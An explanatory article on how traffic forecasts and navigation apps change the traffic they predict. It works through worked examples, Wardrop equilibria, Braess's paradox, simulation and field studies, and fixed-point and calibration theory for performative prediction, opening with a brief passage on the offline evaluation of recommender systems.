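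That filter can also eliminate good models. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes that standard tests commonly treat an item with no recorded response as irrelevant to the user. A model therefore loses points for recommending a good video that the old system never showed. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), Said, Pera and Ekstrand point out that reweighting doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how the user would have responded. They think collecting new data from users is promising but hard to scale.

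Some researchers correct for part of the problem. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) tests a video feed on the last days of its log and uses inverse propensity weights to adjust for each video's position. Researchers have no standard test design to adopt. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares model rankings from ordinary, sparse logs with rankings from much more complete user feedback. How well the rankings agreed depended on the dataset and on what the complete feedback was used to measure, and no design was best in every case.

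Academic tests also usually score a model at a single point in time, so they miss what happens when it retrains on data it has influenced. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated repeated retraining and found that some methods recommended a narrower range of items over time and favoured popular ones more. But their simulated users chose at random from 30 recommendations and gave ratings that didn't depend on the item. The simulation can therefore show how exposure builds up, but not whether a model has learned what people like.

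## How a forecast of light traffic fills the road

One driver who follows a traffic app's advice barely changes the travel time on the recommended road, but if thousands follow the same advice, the forecast of light traffic can turn out badly wrong.

### The two-road example

Suppose 2,500 people drive from a suburb to the city centre each morning and can choose between two roads. The main road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. The side road takes 10 + n/100 minutes, where n is the number of cars on it. At first, 500 drivers who never look at an app use the side road, so it takes 10 + 500/100 = 15 minutes. The other 2,000 use the main road.

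Those 2,000 drivers then install an app, which correctly reports that the side road takes 15 minutes. All of them are followers (drivers who choose their route by the forecast), so they all switch. With 2,500 cars on it, the side road takes 35 minutes, 5 minutes longer than the road they left. The app then reports 35 minutes, so the followers return to the main road and the side road takes 15 minutes again.

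| Report | Reported minutes, side road | Followers who take it | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2,000 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 2,000 | 35 |

If the app always reports the latest travel time, the cycle never ends. A report below 30 minutes leads to a 35-minute trip, and a report above 30 leads to a 15-minute trip, so the reports are self-negating. Each report is wrong by 20 minutes. But over time the reports and the trips both average 25 minutes, so an operator who compared only the averages would not notice the errors.

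### Wardrop equilibrium

The followers have a reason to switch as long as one road is faster than the other. The two roads take the same time when:

10 + n/100 = 30

This gives n = 2,000. Since 500 drivers are already on the side road, 1,500 followers switch and 500 stay on the main road. Nobody can now save time by changing roads, because a driver who left the side road would still need 30 minutes and one who joined it would need slightly more.

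Transport researchers call this balance a Wardrop equilibrium. Wardrop described it in 1952 as a state in which all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be faster (Davis, 2009, *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information*).

Drivers as a group are worse off at the equilibrium than they were before the app. The average trip used to take 27 minutes: 15 for the 500 drivers on the side road and 30 for the other 2,000. At the equilibrium, everybody takes 30 minutes. The followers gain nothing, and the 500 original users of the side road each lose 15 minutes. If only 500 followers switched, the side road would take 20 minutes and the average would fall to 26, the lowest possible. But each driver left on the main road could then save almost 10 minutes by switching, so more of them would switch.

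Economists call the ratio of the equilibrium to the best result the price of anarchy. Here it is 30/26, or about 1.15. The ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where delay rises linearly with the number of cars, according to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025).

### What determines the size of the error

The error in the first report is the number of followers who switch multiplied by the delay each one adds, or 2,000 × 1/100 = 20 minutes. With fewer followers, the error is smaller and the app can shorten the average trip. The table keeps the total at 2,500 drivers and assumes that every follower acts on the reported time of 15 minutes.

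| Followers | Side road takes | Error in the report | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 27 |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 10 | 27 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

The error also depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. If each additional 100 cars added 2 minutes instead of 1, the 2,000 followers would lengthen the trip from 15 minutes to 55. Real roads can be much more sensitive when they are nearly full. Davis simulated a two-lane freeway with a stalled car blocking the right lane, and the average travel time jumped abruptly when traffic rose about 1%, from 455 to 460 vehicles per hour in each lane.

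Old information makes overreaction more likely. Suppose the 2,000 followers set out in 20 groups of 100, and no car leaves the side road in the meantime. If each group sees the current travel time, the first 15 groups take the side road, which raises its travel time to 30 minutes, and the last five stay on the main road. But if the report is five groups out of date, the last group still sees 29 minutes, so all 20 take the side road and the trip takes 35 minutes.

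Davis found this kind of overreaction when he added a slower bypass to the simulated freeway and let drivers choose a route based on the latest travel times. Those times came from cars that had already finished the trip, so they reflected earlier traffic. Travel times on the freeway rose and fell in a cycle of about 17 minutes, mainly because the jam behind the stalled car took that long to clear. Similar cycles appeared whenever the freeway became congested enough for drivers to choose the bypass.

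The error is also larger when everybody gets the same advice. If the app recommended the side road to only three-quarters of its followers, 1,500 would switch and both roads would take 30 minutes. Choosing the right fraction, though, requires knowing how many drivers will follow the advice. Carissimo and colleagues used simple learning programs in place of drivers and chose which signals the programs received. With the right signals, the programs settled on the best routes for the group, but human drivers may learn differently.

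### Models of routing apps

In the two-road example, the app's information is always one round behind. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that traffic can oscillate even without this delay. In its mathematical model, the road network has one entrance and one exit. Every driver wants the fastest route, knows the current congestion everywhere and can change route at the next junction. The network has a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver could save time by switching routes, but traffic may never settle into it. With two parallel highways, drivers can keep switching between them indefinitely.

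Earlier models usually assumed that drivers change their routes much more slowly than traffic moves, for example from one day to the next. Bianchin and Pasqualetti let both change at the same speed. They propose slowing drivers' reactions, for instance by limiting how often apps update their advice. More current information therefore doesn't guarantee steadier traffic if drivers also react faster. Their model doesn't include queues that block the junction behind them, an important feature of real jams.

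*Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) studies a similar set of parallel routes and identifies types of traffic information that keep it stable and free-flowing.

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, model two routes on which traffic always reaches a stable equilibrium. Some drivers follow an app, and the rest divide between the routes in fixed proportions. Each route has a maximum capacity, and the two together have room for everybody. But when many drivers use the app and nearly all follow its advice, the average trip is likely to take longer, as it does at the equilibrium in the two-road example.

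The model also shows that a queue can form at a road's entrance, which the two-road example leaves out. Suppose a road can take in 2,000 cars an hour and the app attracts 2,300 to it. The queue grows by 300 cars every hour, even if the second road has room for them. The app in the model compares only travel times on the two routes, so the queue doesn't change its advice. Toso and colleagues supported their results with a simulation of individual vehicles.

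Cabannes's model divides drivers into app users and others. In the model, as more drivers use apps, traffic moves closer to a Wardrop equilibrium, which can lengthen total travel time and send more cars through residential streets.

#### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everybody's trip. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) presents his original example. Six cars travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. Each route includes a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes for each car on it, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for each car on it. At equilibrium, three cars take each route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

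Now a builder adds a short link that takes 10 minutes plus 1 per car and lets a driver use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, 2 less than before. But that driver also slows the three cars on the second narrow road to 93 minutes, so one of them switches to the link too and takes 92. With two cars on each of the three routes, every trip takes 92 minutes and no driver can do better by switching alone, although all six would be faster if nobody used the link.

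Bittihn and Schadschneider tested whether traffic information would prevent this. They simulated individual cars on a network of the same shape, with some randomness in how the cars moved. In one version, drivers chose routes based on their own past trips, and in another they used predictions like those of a navigation app. Both kinds of information led drivers to the equilibrium, including in cases where the new road made everybody slower.

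Drivers with only their own experience to go on reached the same result, so the paradox doesn't require an app. The paradox does depend on the amount of traffic. The new road shortened trips when there were few cars, but when there were very many, the network jammed and the researchers found no equilibrium.

### Simulations of whole cities

These models show that overreaction and longer trips are possible, but not how common they are in real cities. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) notes that most studies of navigation systems model a single corridor or a small network. Drivers in a city have many more routes and destinations, which could spread the followers over more roads.

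Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome for *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024). They took the trips from GPS records and got routes for them from real services, including Google Maps, TomTom and Bing Maps. They then raised the share of cars following one service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to represent drivers' imperfect knowledge.

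In heavy traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but when more drivers used them, the effect depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19–22% when every driver followed them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers followed Google Maps, or 20% followed Bing Maps. When many more drivers used these services, emissions rose above the level without any app, by 2.2% for Google Maps and 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this may be because the services sent cars to a few major roads that were already busy.

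The pattern in Rome resembles the two-road example, where 500 followers shorten the average trip and 2,000 lengthen it. However, the study measured emissions, which are only indirectly related to travel time. The researchers also requested routes for future dates, so the services based their routes on typical traffic and could not react to jams in the simulation. The results therefore show the effect of giving many drivers similar advice, but not whether live updates would relieve the jams or cause oscillations.

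In all three cities, the services moved traffic towards highways and other major roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on these roads rose from 18% with no app users to 36% with every driver following a service. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017) reports the opposite effect in a model, with wider app use moving cars off freeways and on to smaller roads with traffic lights and stop signs. Both results can be right if the routes drivers take without an app differ. Drivers who normally stay on the freeway may discover side streets, while those who already use side streets may learn that the highway is faster.

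Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, also simulated individual vehicles. They compared drivers who change route mid-trip on an app's advice with drivers who keep to a fixed route. Like the studies above, this one can test a mechanism but doesn't measure what apps have done on real roads.

### When information saves time

Traffic information is most useful when something has happened that drivers don't know about. Suppose an accident in the two-road example lengthens the trip on the main road from 30 minutes to 60. Without an app, the average trip takes 51 minutes. If the app reports 15 minutes for the side road and all 2,000 followers switch, every trip takes 35 minutes. The report is still 20 minutes too low, but the advice is good, because even the crowded side road is much faster than the main road. Only the 500 drivers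 who were already on the side road have a longer trip.

Jane Macfarlane, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The National that rerouting drivers around congestion is necessary to manage it. She criticizes the apps because their routes don't account for all of society's needs.

Cornacchia and colleagues report that in a Google simulation of Salt Lake City, the company's routing reduced average travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%. Like the harmful results above, these figures come from a simulation, and Google was assessing its own product.

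### An experiment in ten American cities

The best field evidence is a six-month experiment that Google ran in ten large American cities. Two of its engineers, Arora and Kreidieh (2026), describe it in *The power of collaboration*, and *Nature Cities* published the full study in June 2026. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested stretches of road and changed Google Maps to treat them as slower than they were and recommend other routes with similar travel times. The whole city alternated between the modified and normal versions on different days.

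The change affected the recommended route on fewer than 2% of trips. On the chosen stretches, speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption fell by 0.5–1%. On all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. A 0.35% increase would shorten a 30-minute trip by about 6 seconds. The estimates for all affected roads were less certain than those for the chosen stretches.

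The benefit varied by city. On the chosen stretches in Los Angeles, speeds rose by about 4.6%, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). Rerouted drivers took about 30 seconds longer on average. The researchers also estimated large savings in emissions if cities kept the change permanently, but iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* notes that these savings were calculated rather than measured.

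This is evidence that individually chosen routes leave room for improvement. In the two-road example, the average trip takes 30 minutes at the Wardrop equilibrium and 26 when fewer drivers take the side road, even though some drivers could then save time by switching roads. Google's change similarly directed a few drivers to a slightly slower route for the benefit of others. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor who did not take part in the study, told reporters that it supports traffic engineers' long-held view that diverting a few cars from an almost full major road can make a noticeable difference.

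The gains were far smaller than some simulations of coordinated routing have suggested. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which centrally chosen routes reduced the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. But that simulation optimised drivers' routes across the network, while Google changed fewer than 2% of trips. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, explained that they kept the change small partly because faster roads could encourage more people to drive.

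The experiment compared two versions of Google Maps, and drivers could use the app on both kinds of day, so it doesn't show whether navigation apps make traffic better or worse overall. According to Geography Education's *mapping apps may make traffic worse* (2018), Bayen said that nobody had yet determined whether apps help or harm traffic across a whole region. The experiment also didn't test whether drivers overreact to forecasts.

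### Traffic on side streets

Local complaints about traffic apps are much more common than measurements of their effect. The best-known case is Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018, it banned non-residents from most of its streets during rush hours. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that the police chief blamed apps such as Waze, which regularly directed thousands of cars a day through the town.

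The ban sent traffic back to the main roads, according to BTPM (2018). This shows that the town could keep through traffic out, but not how much of it the apps had caused. Drivers had used Leonia as a detour for decades, and Waze replied that the problem of spreading traffic over large and small roads was older than navigation apps. To measure the apps' effect, researchers would need traffic counts from before and after people started using them, and counts from similar towns or another way to account for general growth in traffic.

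Similar complaints come from Europe. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, a critic in France says he has seen apps recommend secondary roads when the main road was hardly congested. Joop's *Gps-navigatie maakt wegen en straten onveiliger, jaagt overheid op kosten* reports that the Dutch municipality of Altena closed roads in four villages to through traffic during the morning rush hour. It also cites British figures in which country roads carry 45% of traffic but account for 60% of road deaths. The figures cover all traffic on those roads, so they don't show whether app users on a detour are at greater risk.

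These reports are good evidence that through traffic is a serious problem for some towns, but weak evidence of how much apps add to it. They also describe only the roads that gained traffic, and a full accounting would have to include the roads that lost it. If 300 cars an hour leave a freeway for a village street, people in the village notice them, while drivers still on the freeway may not notice that their trip is slightly shorter.

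California may soon require a study of this kind. Unwire.hk reported in September 2026 that the state legislature had passed AB 2015, which was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would require the state transportation agency to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads, including whether they move congestion from one to the other, and to report by 1 January 2028.

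## Whether a traffic forecast can still be right once drivers have seen it

In the two-road example, every report on the side road was wrong by 20 minutes because all 2,000 followers reacted to it the same way. The operator could instead allow for their reaction and publish a travel time that will be correct once they have chosen their routes. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function, so the operator needs to know whether one exists and how to find it.

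### The 1954 theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani studied public predictions of prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if outcomes stay within a fixed range and never jump when the prediction changes slightly.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof for a single number. Suppose predictions and outcomes both lie between L and U, and let d(p) = R(p) − p be the outcome minus the prediction. The outcome can't be below L or above U, so d(L) ≥ 0 and d(U) ≤ 0. If d is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at some prediction p from L to U, and there R(p) = p. For several numbers, such as the travel times on many roads, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

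The two-road example meets the conditions if the followers differ in how much they like the side road. Suppose that 50(50 − p) of them take it when the app forecasts p minutes, for forecasts between 10 and 50. All 2,000 then take it at a forecast of 10 minutes, half at 30 and none at 50. Adding the 500 drivers who always use the side road gives:

R(p) = 10 + [500 + 50(50 − p)] / 100 = 40 − 0.5p

A forecast of 15 minutes leads to a trip of 32.5 minutes, and a forecast of 35 minutes leads to a trip of 22.5 minutes. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting trip time, is 40/1.5, or about 26.7 minutes. At that forecast, about 1,167 followers take the side road, which then carries about 1,667 cars and takes 26.7 minutes.

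The theorem doesn't show that a correct forecast is good for drivers. The average trip takes 27.8 minutes with the correct forecast, up from 27 before the app existed. A forecast of 40 minutes would be 20 minutes too high, but because only 500 followers would then take the side road, the average trip would fall to 26 minutes, the lowest possible.

### When the response jumps

Under the original all-or-nothing rule, all 2,000 followers switch together, so no forecast is correct. Even the best one, just under 30 minutes, is about 5 minutes too low because it leads to a 35-minute trip. A forecast of exactly 30 would come true if 1,500 followers took the side road and 500 did not, but the rule doesn't make them split that way.

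Drivers' response to a forecast always has jumps, because the number of cars is whole. But if followers change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, each jump is only a hundredth of a minute, so some forecast will be right to within that margin. The all-or-nothing rule fails because 2,000 drivers change their minds at the same forecast.

Travel times can also jump. Suppose the side road takes 20 minutes with up to 1,000 cars and 40 minutes with more, while the main road still takes 30. No split of the traffic makes the two roads equally fast, so there is no Wardrop equilibrium in the usual sense. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (2025) notes this problem and uses a different definition of equilibrium for such roads.

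Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Correcting the forecast after each trip

An operator who doesn't know the response function could publish the last observed travel time as the next forecast. This is a simple form of retraining. Whether it works depends on the slope b, because each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b.

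With R(p) = 40 − 0.5p, each update halves the forecast's distance from the fixed point, and the forecast settles at 26.7 minutes. If the app instead has 5,000 followers who respond in the same proportions, 125(50 − p) of them take the side road. The response becomes R(p) = 77.5 − 1.25p, with a fixed point of about 34.4 minutes. Each update then overshoots the fixed point and lands further from it than the last. Every case in the table starts with a forecast of 30 minutes.

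| Morning | 2,000 followers | 5,000 followers | 5,000 followers, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 43.1 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
| 6 | 26.6 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

In the middle case, the swings grow until the forecast exceeds 50 minutes and no follower takes the side road. After that, the forecasts alternate between 15 and 58.75 minutes, so this procedure never produces a correct forecast, even though one exists.

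In the last column, the operator moves the forecast only halfway to the latest travel time. In general, if the operator moves it a fraction s of the way, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − s(1 − b). With s = 0.5 and b = −1.25, this factor is −0.125, so each morning's update removes seven-eighths of the distance. Smaller steps prevent overshooting, but they can't help when b is above 1, because then even a small step towards the latest travel time moves the forecast away from the fixed point.

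These calculations, like the basic theory of performative prediction, assume that people respond to each forecast in the same way, whatever happened before. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the app compares each recommended route with the driver's default route. If drivers value reliable advice, a run of recommended routes that turn out slower makes them less likely to follow later recommendations.

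If drivers lost trust in the app, its forecasts could become steadier and more accurate because they would influence traffic less. If half of the 5,000 followers stopped using the app, the slope would shrink to −0.625, and forecasts that repeat the last travel time would settle at about 28.5 minutes.

### Consistent route guidance

An operator can also search for the fixed point in a computer model, so that drivers see only the final forecast. Transport researchers call this the problem of consistent anticipatory route guidance. Guidance is anticipatory if it uses forecasts of future traffic, and consistent if those forecasts still hold after drivers react. *New Algorithmic Approaches for the Anticipatory Route Guidance Generation Problem* (Crittin and Bierlaire, 2001) credits a 1992 thesis by Kaysi with proposing consistency as a remedy for overreaction.

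*Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance* (Bottom, 2000) divides the calculation into three maps, or rules that turn one set of quantities into another. The table applies them to the example with 2,000 followers, starting from an assumed travel time of 25 minutes.

| Map | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Turns traffic conditions into messages | The app shows 25 minutes |
| Routing | Turns messages into route choices | 1,250 followers take the side road |
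| Network loading | Turns route choices into traffic conditions | 1,750 cars take 27.5 minutes |

The calculated travel time is 2.5 minutes longer than the assumed one, so the guidance is not consistent. An assumed time of 26.7 minutes would be a fixed point, because the calculation would return 26.7. The calculation can also start with the messages or the route choices instead of the travel time, and if one of these three versions has a fixed point, so do the other two. In a real network, each quantity is a long list, such as the travel time on every road in every period.

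The difference between a forecast and a message matters because drivers often receive only a summary. Suppose the app shows "clear" if it forecasts less than 25 minutes and "busy" otherwise, and that 1,600 followers take the side road when it shows "clear" and 600 when it shows "busy". Showing "clear" leads to a trip of 31 minutes and showing "busy" leads to one of 21, so both messages are wrong. The trip time jumps by 10 minutes when the message changes, and Bottom notes that any system with a limited set of messages has such jumps. Crittin and Bierlaire explain that when there is no fixed point, no message will match what drivers experience, so in practice engineers look for one that comes close enough.

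Bottom also describes an early guidance program, SAVaNT, that had the all-or-nothing problem. The program calculated the fastest routes, sent every guided car along them in a traffic simulation, and used the resulting travel times to calculate new routes. Because the number of possible sets of routes was finite, the program had to either settle on one set or cycle through several. When it used the simulated times directly, it always ended up cycling.

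#### Who sees the message

A consistent forecast also depends on which drivers receive it and where. In an example from Bottom, 100 cars per period normally split 25, 25 and 50 among three routes. An accident cuts the first route's capacity to 10. A roadside sign stands where the first two routes separate, so drivers see it only after they have ruled out the third.

A model in which everyone knows about the accident predicts flows of 10, 30 and 60. This implies that 40 cars will reach the sign, so the model diverts three-quarters of them. But drivers who have not heard about the accident set out as usual, so 50 cars arrive. Diverting three-quarters of these leaves about 13 on a route that can take only 10, and the queue eventually blocks the fork. A model that accounted for who could see the sign would divert 80%, giving sustainable flows of 10, 40 and 50.

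Guidance can therefore be wrong on the road even if it is consistent in a model. Bottom cites Leonid Engelson's similar distinction between forecasts that come true and those that only agree with a model's own output. If the operator assumes that 2,000 drivers will follow the guidance, the model's consistent forecast is 26.7 minutes, but if 5,000 follow it, the trip will take about 44 minutes.

#### Finding a consistent forecast

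In *The Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem*, Bottom, Kachani and Perakis (2006) try to generate messages to drivers that do not become "self-defeating prophecies". They prove that a solution exists in a network where drivers can change route during the trip, under certain conditions on traffic flows and travel times. Their proof covers only messages that give complete information about travel times, and they leave shorter summaries to future work.

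They find a solution with an averaging method, which makes partial updates like the half steps above. In the best-known version, the method of successive averages, the first update moves the forecast all the way to the model's result, the second half the way, the third a third of the way, and so on. With 5,000 followers and a starting forecast of 30 minutes, the forecast moves to 40, 33.75, 34.3 and then 34.4 minutes. The steps shrink, which averages out random variation in the simulated traffic, but slowly enough that the forecast can reach the fixed point from any distance.

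In Bottom's tests on a small simulated network, this method found a fixed point in every case with moderate random noise. A variant that also averages the successive forecasts was two to four times faster when noise was low or moderate, and about equally fast otherwise. Speed matters because each step requires a new traffic simulation, and a forecast that takes too long to calculate is out of date by the time drivers see it.

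### Slower updates and different advice

Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose limiting how often an app changes its advice, which gives traffic time to respond before the next update. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* notes that today's platforms update their advice about as quickly as drivers' choices change the traffic.

But when updates are further apart, more drivers act on the same message. If 2,000 followers set out evenly over an hour, about 167 see each message when it changes every 5 minutes, and 1,000 see it when it changes every half hour. If they all take the side road and no cars leave it in the meantime, they add about 1.7 minutes to the trip in the first case and 10 in the second. Bottom warns that long intervals can move congestion to another road and possibly make it worse.

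Giving drivers different advice avoids this problem because the app, rather than the all-or-nothing rule, then determines how its followers divide between the roads. If it sends three-quarters of them to the side road, a forecast of 30 minutes is correct. If only 80% of the drivers told to take the side road do so, the app must recommend it to 1,875 of the 2,000 to get the same result.

A roadside sign can't show each driver a separate message, but Bottom points out that it can split drivers between routes by alternating messages. If all drivers complied, showing the detour 80% of the time would send about 80% of them that way.

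Some systems don't use forecasts. They adjust the share of drivers sent to each road in proportion to the difference in current travel times, rather than sending everyone to the faster road. Bottom describes simulations by Pavlis and Papageorgiou in which simple controllers of this general type led to nearly the same traffic pattern as guidance based on the times drivers would experience. The simulated networks had two parallel main routes with many connections between them, so drivers could correct a bad choice mid-trip. Current travel times are a poorer guide on long roads with few exits.

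### Stable and optimal models

A machine-learning model usually makes many predictions and may not be able to get them all right, so researchers compare its error with that of other models. Let Err(h, f) be the average error of model h on data that people produce while model f is in use.

- Model f is performatively stable if Err(f, f) ≤ Err(h, f) for every alternative h. No other model does better on the data that f produces.
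- Model f is performatively optimal if Err(f, f) ≤ Err(h, h) for every alternative h. No other model would do better on the data it would itself produce.

An operator can check for stability by training a new model on the current data and seeing whether its error is lower. Checking for optimality is harder, because the current data generally don't show how people would react to another model. In the two-road example with the gradual response, the forecast of 26.7 minutes is both stable and optimal, since its error is zero. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when the best possible error is above zero.

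The retraining theorem mentioned in connection with the four-video example comes from Perdomo and colleagues (2020). It applies when engineers fit, in each round, the model that has the lowest error on the data from the previous one. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, its condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the points in one would have to move to match the other.
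- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the error (its rate of change as the parameters change) can differ between two data points one unit apart.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may not converge if any of the three assumptions is dropped.

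Suppose the error of a single traffic forecast is ½(y − p)², where y is the actual travel time and p is the forecast. The slope of the error is then p − y, which changes by 1 when either the travel time or the forecast changes by a minute, so β and γ are both 1. Raising the forecast by a minute changes the travel time by |b| minutes, so ε = |b| and the condition becomes |b| < 1. The example with 2,000 followers meets this condition, with a factor of 0.5, but the example with 5,000 does not. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for full retraining, so it doesn't rule out the half steps that worked in the second example.

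### Calibration without continuity

An all-or-nothing response doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can change the travel time by 20 minutes. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that calibrated public predictions are possible even then, if the forecaster can choose predictions partly at random.

The paper evaluates predictions with a set of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) that assigns a weight to a case according to its known features, x, and its prediction, p. A predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. If the weight is always 1, the test checks whether the average outcome equals the average prediction, the guarantee Perdomo attributes to the 1954 papers. If the weight is 1 on rainy mornings and 0 on others, the test checks the same thing for rainy mornings only.

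Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn to pass such tests without knowing the response function:

1. The forecaster makes n predictions in turn, observing the outcome of each before making the next.
2. An algorithm chooses each prediction so that past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and predictions.
3. The forecaster keeps all n prediction rules that the algorithm used along the way. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of them at random.

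The response may jump anywhere, provided that outcomes stay within a fixed range. For this guarantee, it is the tests that have to be continuous in p. With outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and any finite set of m such tests with weights between −1 and 1, the average error on every test is at most:

√(m/n) + 4√((ln m + ln(1/δ)) / n)

This holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 100 tests, a million predictions and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.022. The calculation is fast, and its running time grows roughly as m × n².

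The proof assumes that each outcome depends only on the features and prediction of that case. This suits predictions about separate people better than traffic forecasts, where one driver's choice affects the others. A traffic operator could treat each morning's public forecast as one case, but then data would accumulate slowly. After 1,000 mornings, even with a single test, the theorem's limit on the error is 0.30, or 6 minutes if travel times range from 15 to 35 minutes. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

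#### A calibrated prediction that explains nothing

Perdomo then shows that predictions can pass these tests and still be very inaccurate. In the example, an event either happens or does not, and no features distinguish one case from another. If the prediction is p, the probability of the event is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. The probability therefore always differs from the prediction by 0.01, so no single prediction is a fixed point.

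Suppose the forecaster predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half. The event then has a probability of 0.51 when the prediction is 0.5 and 0.491 when it is 0.501. The average prediction and the average probability are both 0.5005, because the two errors cancel out.

A test that gives nearly the same weight to both predictions will show almost no error. The theorem covers bounded tests that are continuous in p, although Perdomo's introduction describes them as all bounded tests. In the proof, the test is fixed first, and the two predictions are then placed close enough together to pass it. A test restricted to predictions of exactly 0.5 would still show that the event happens 51% of the time, so the predictor is not perfectly calibrated at each value.

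The predictor also explains none of the variation in outcomes. The event happens about half the time and each prediction is off by about 0.5, so the mean squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcomes. The largest error any fixed prediction could have is only slightly higher, at 0.2501, for predictions of 0.49 and 0.51. Always predicting 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01, and always predicting 1 would give the same error.

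The random predictor is nevertheless almost perfectly stable. On the data it produces, where the event happens half the time, no other prediction does noticeably better. Perdomo proves that, for events of this kind, any predictor that passes the right tests is approximately stable, measured by squared error. But the random predictor is far from optimal, with 25 times the error the forecaster would get by always predicting 0.

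The same method can produce a calibrated but useless traffic forecast. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the app could forecast 29.9 minutes on a random three-quarters of mornings and 30.1 on the rest. The side road would take 35 minutes after the first forecast and 15 after the second, so its travel time would average 30 minutes across mornings, almost exactly as forecast. But each morning's forecast would be wrong by about 5 or 15 minutes. If the app instead showed 29.9 minutes to three-quarters of the followers and 30.1 to the rest on the same morning, 1,500 would take the side road, and every forecast would be right to within 0.1 minutes.

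## How to test a traffic forecast that drivers act on

When a traffic forecast misses by 20 minutes, the model may have been wrong, or drivers may have changed the traffic by acting on the forecast. In the two-road example, the app forecast 15 minutes for the side road, which would have been exactly right if nobody had seen the forecast. The trip took 35 minutes because all 2,000 followers switched to that road, so the error is not a reason to replace the model.

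Before testing a forecast, an operator has to choose what to compare it with. There are three possible targets:

- the travel time if no driver sees the forecast
- the travel time after drivers have seen it
- the total travel time of all drivers, whether or not they use the app

A forecast can do well on one target and badly on the others. The table uses the version of the example in which followers respond gradually, so a forecast of p minutes leads to a trip of 40 − 0.5p minutes.

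| Forecast | Error, road without the forecast | Trip after the forecast | Error, road with the forecast | Average trip, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 32.3 |
| 26.7 | 11.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 26 |

Each forecast is the best of the three on one target.

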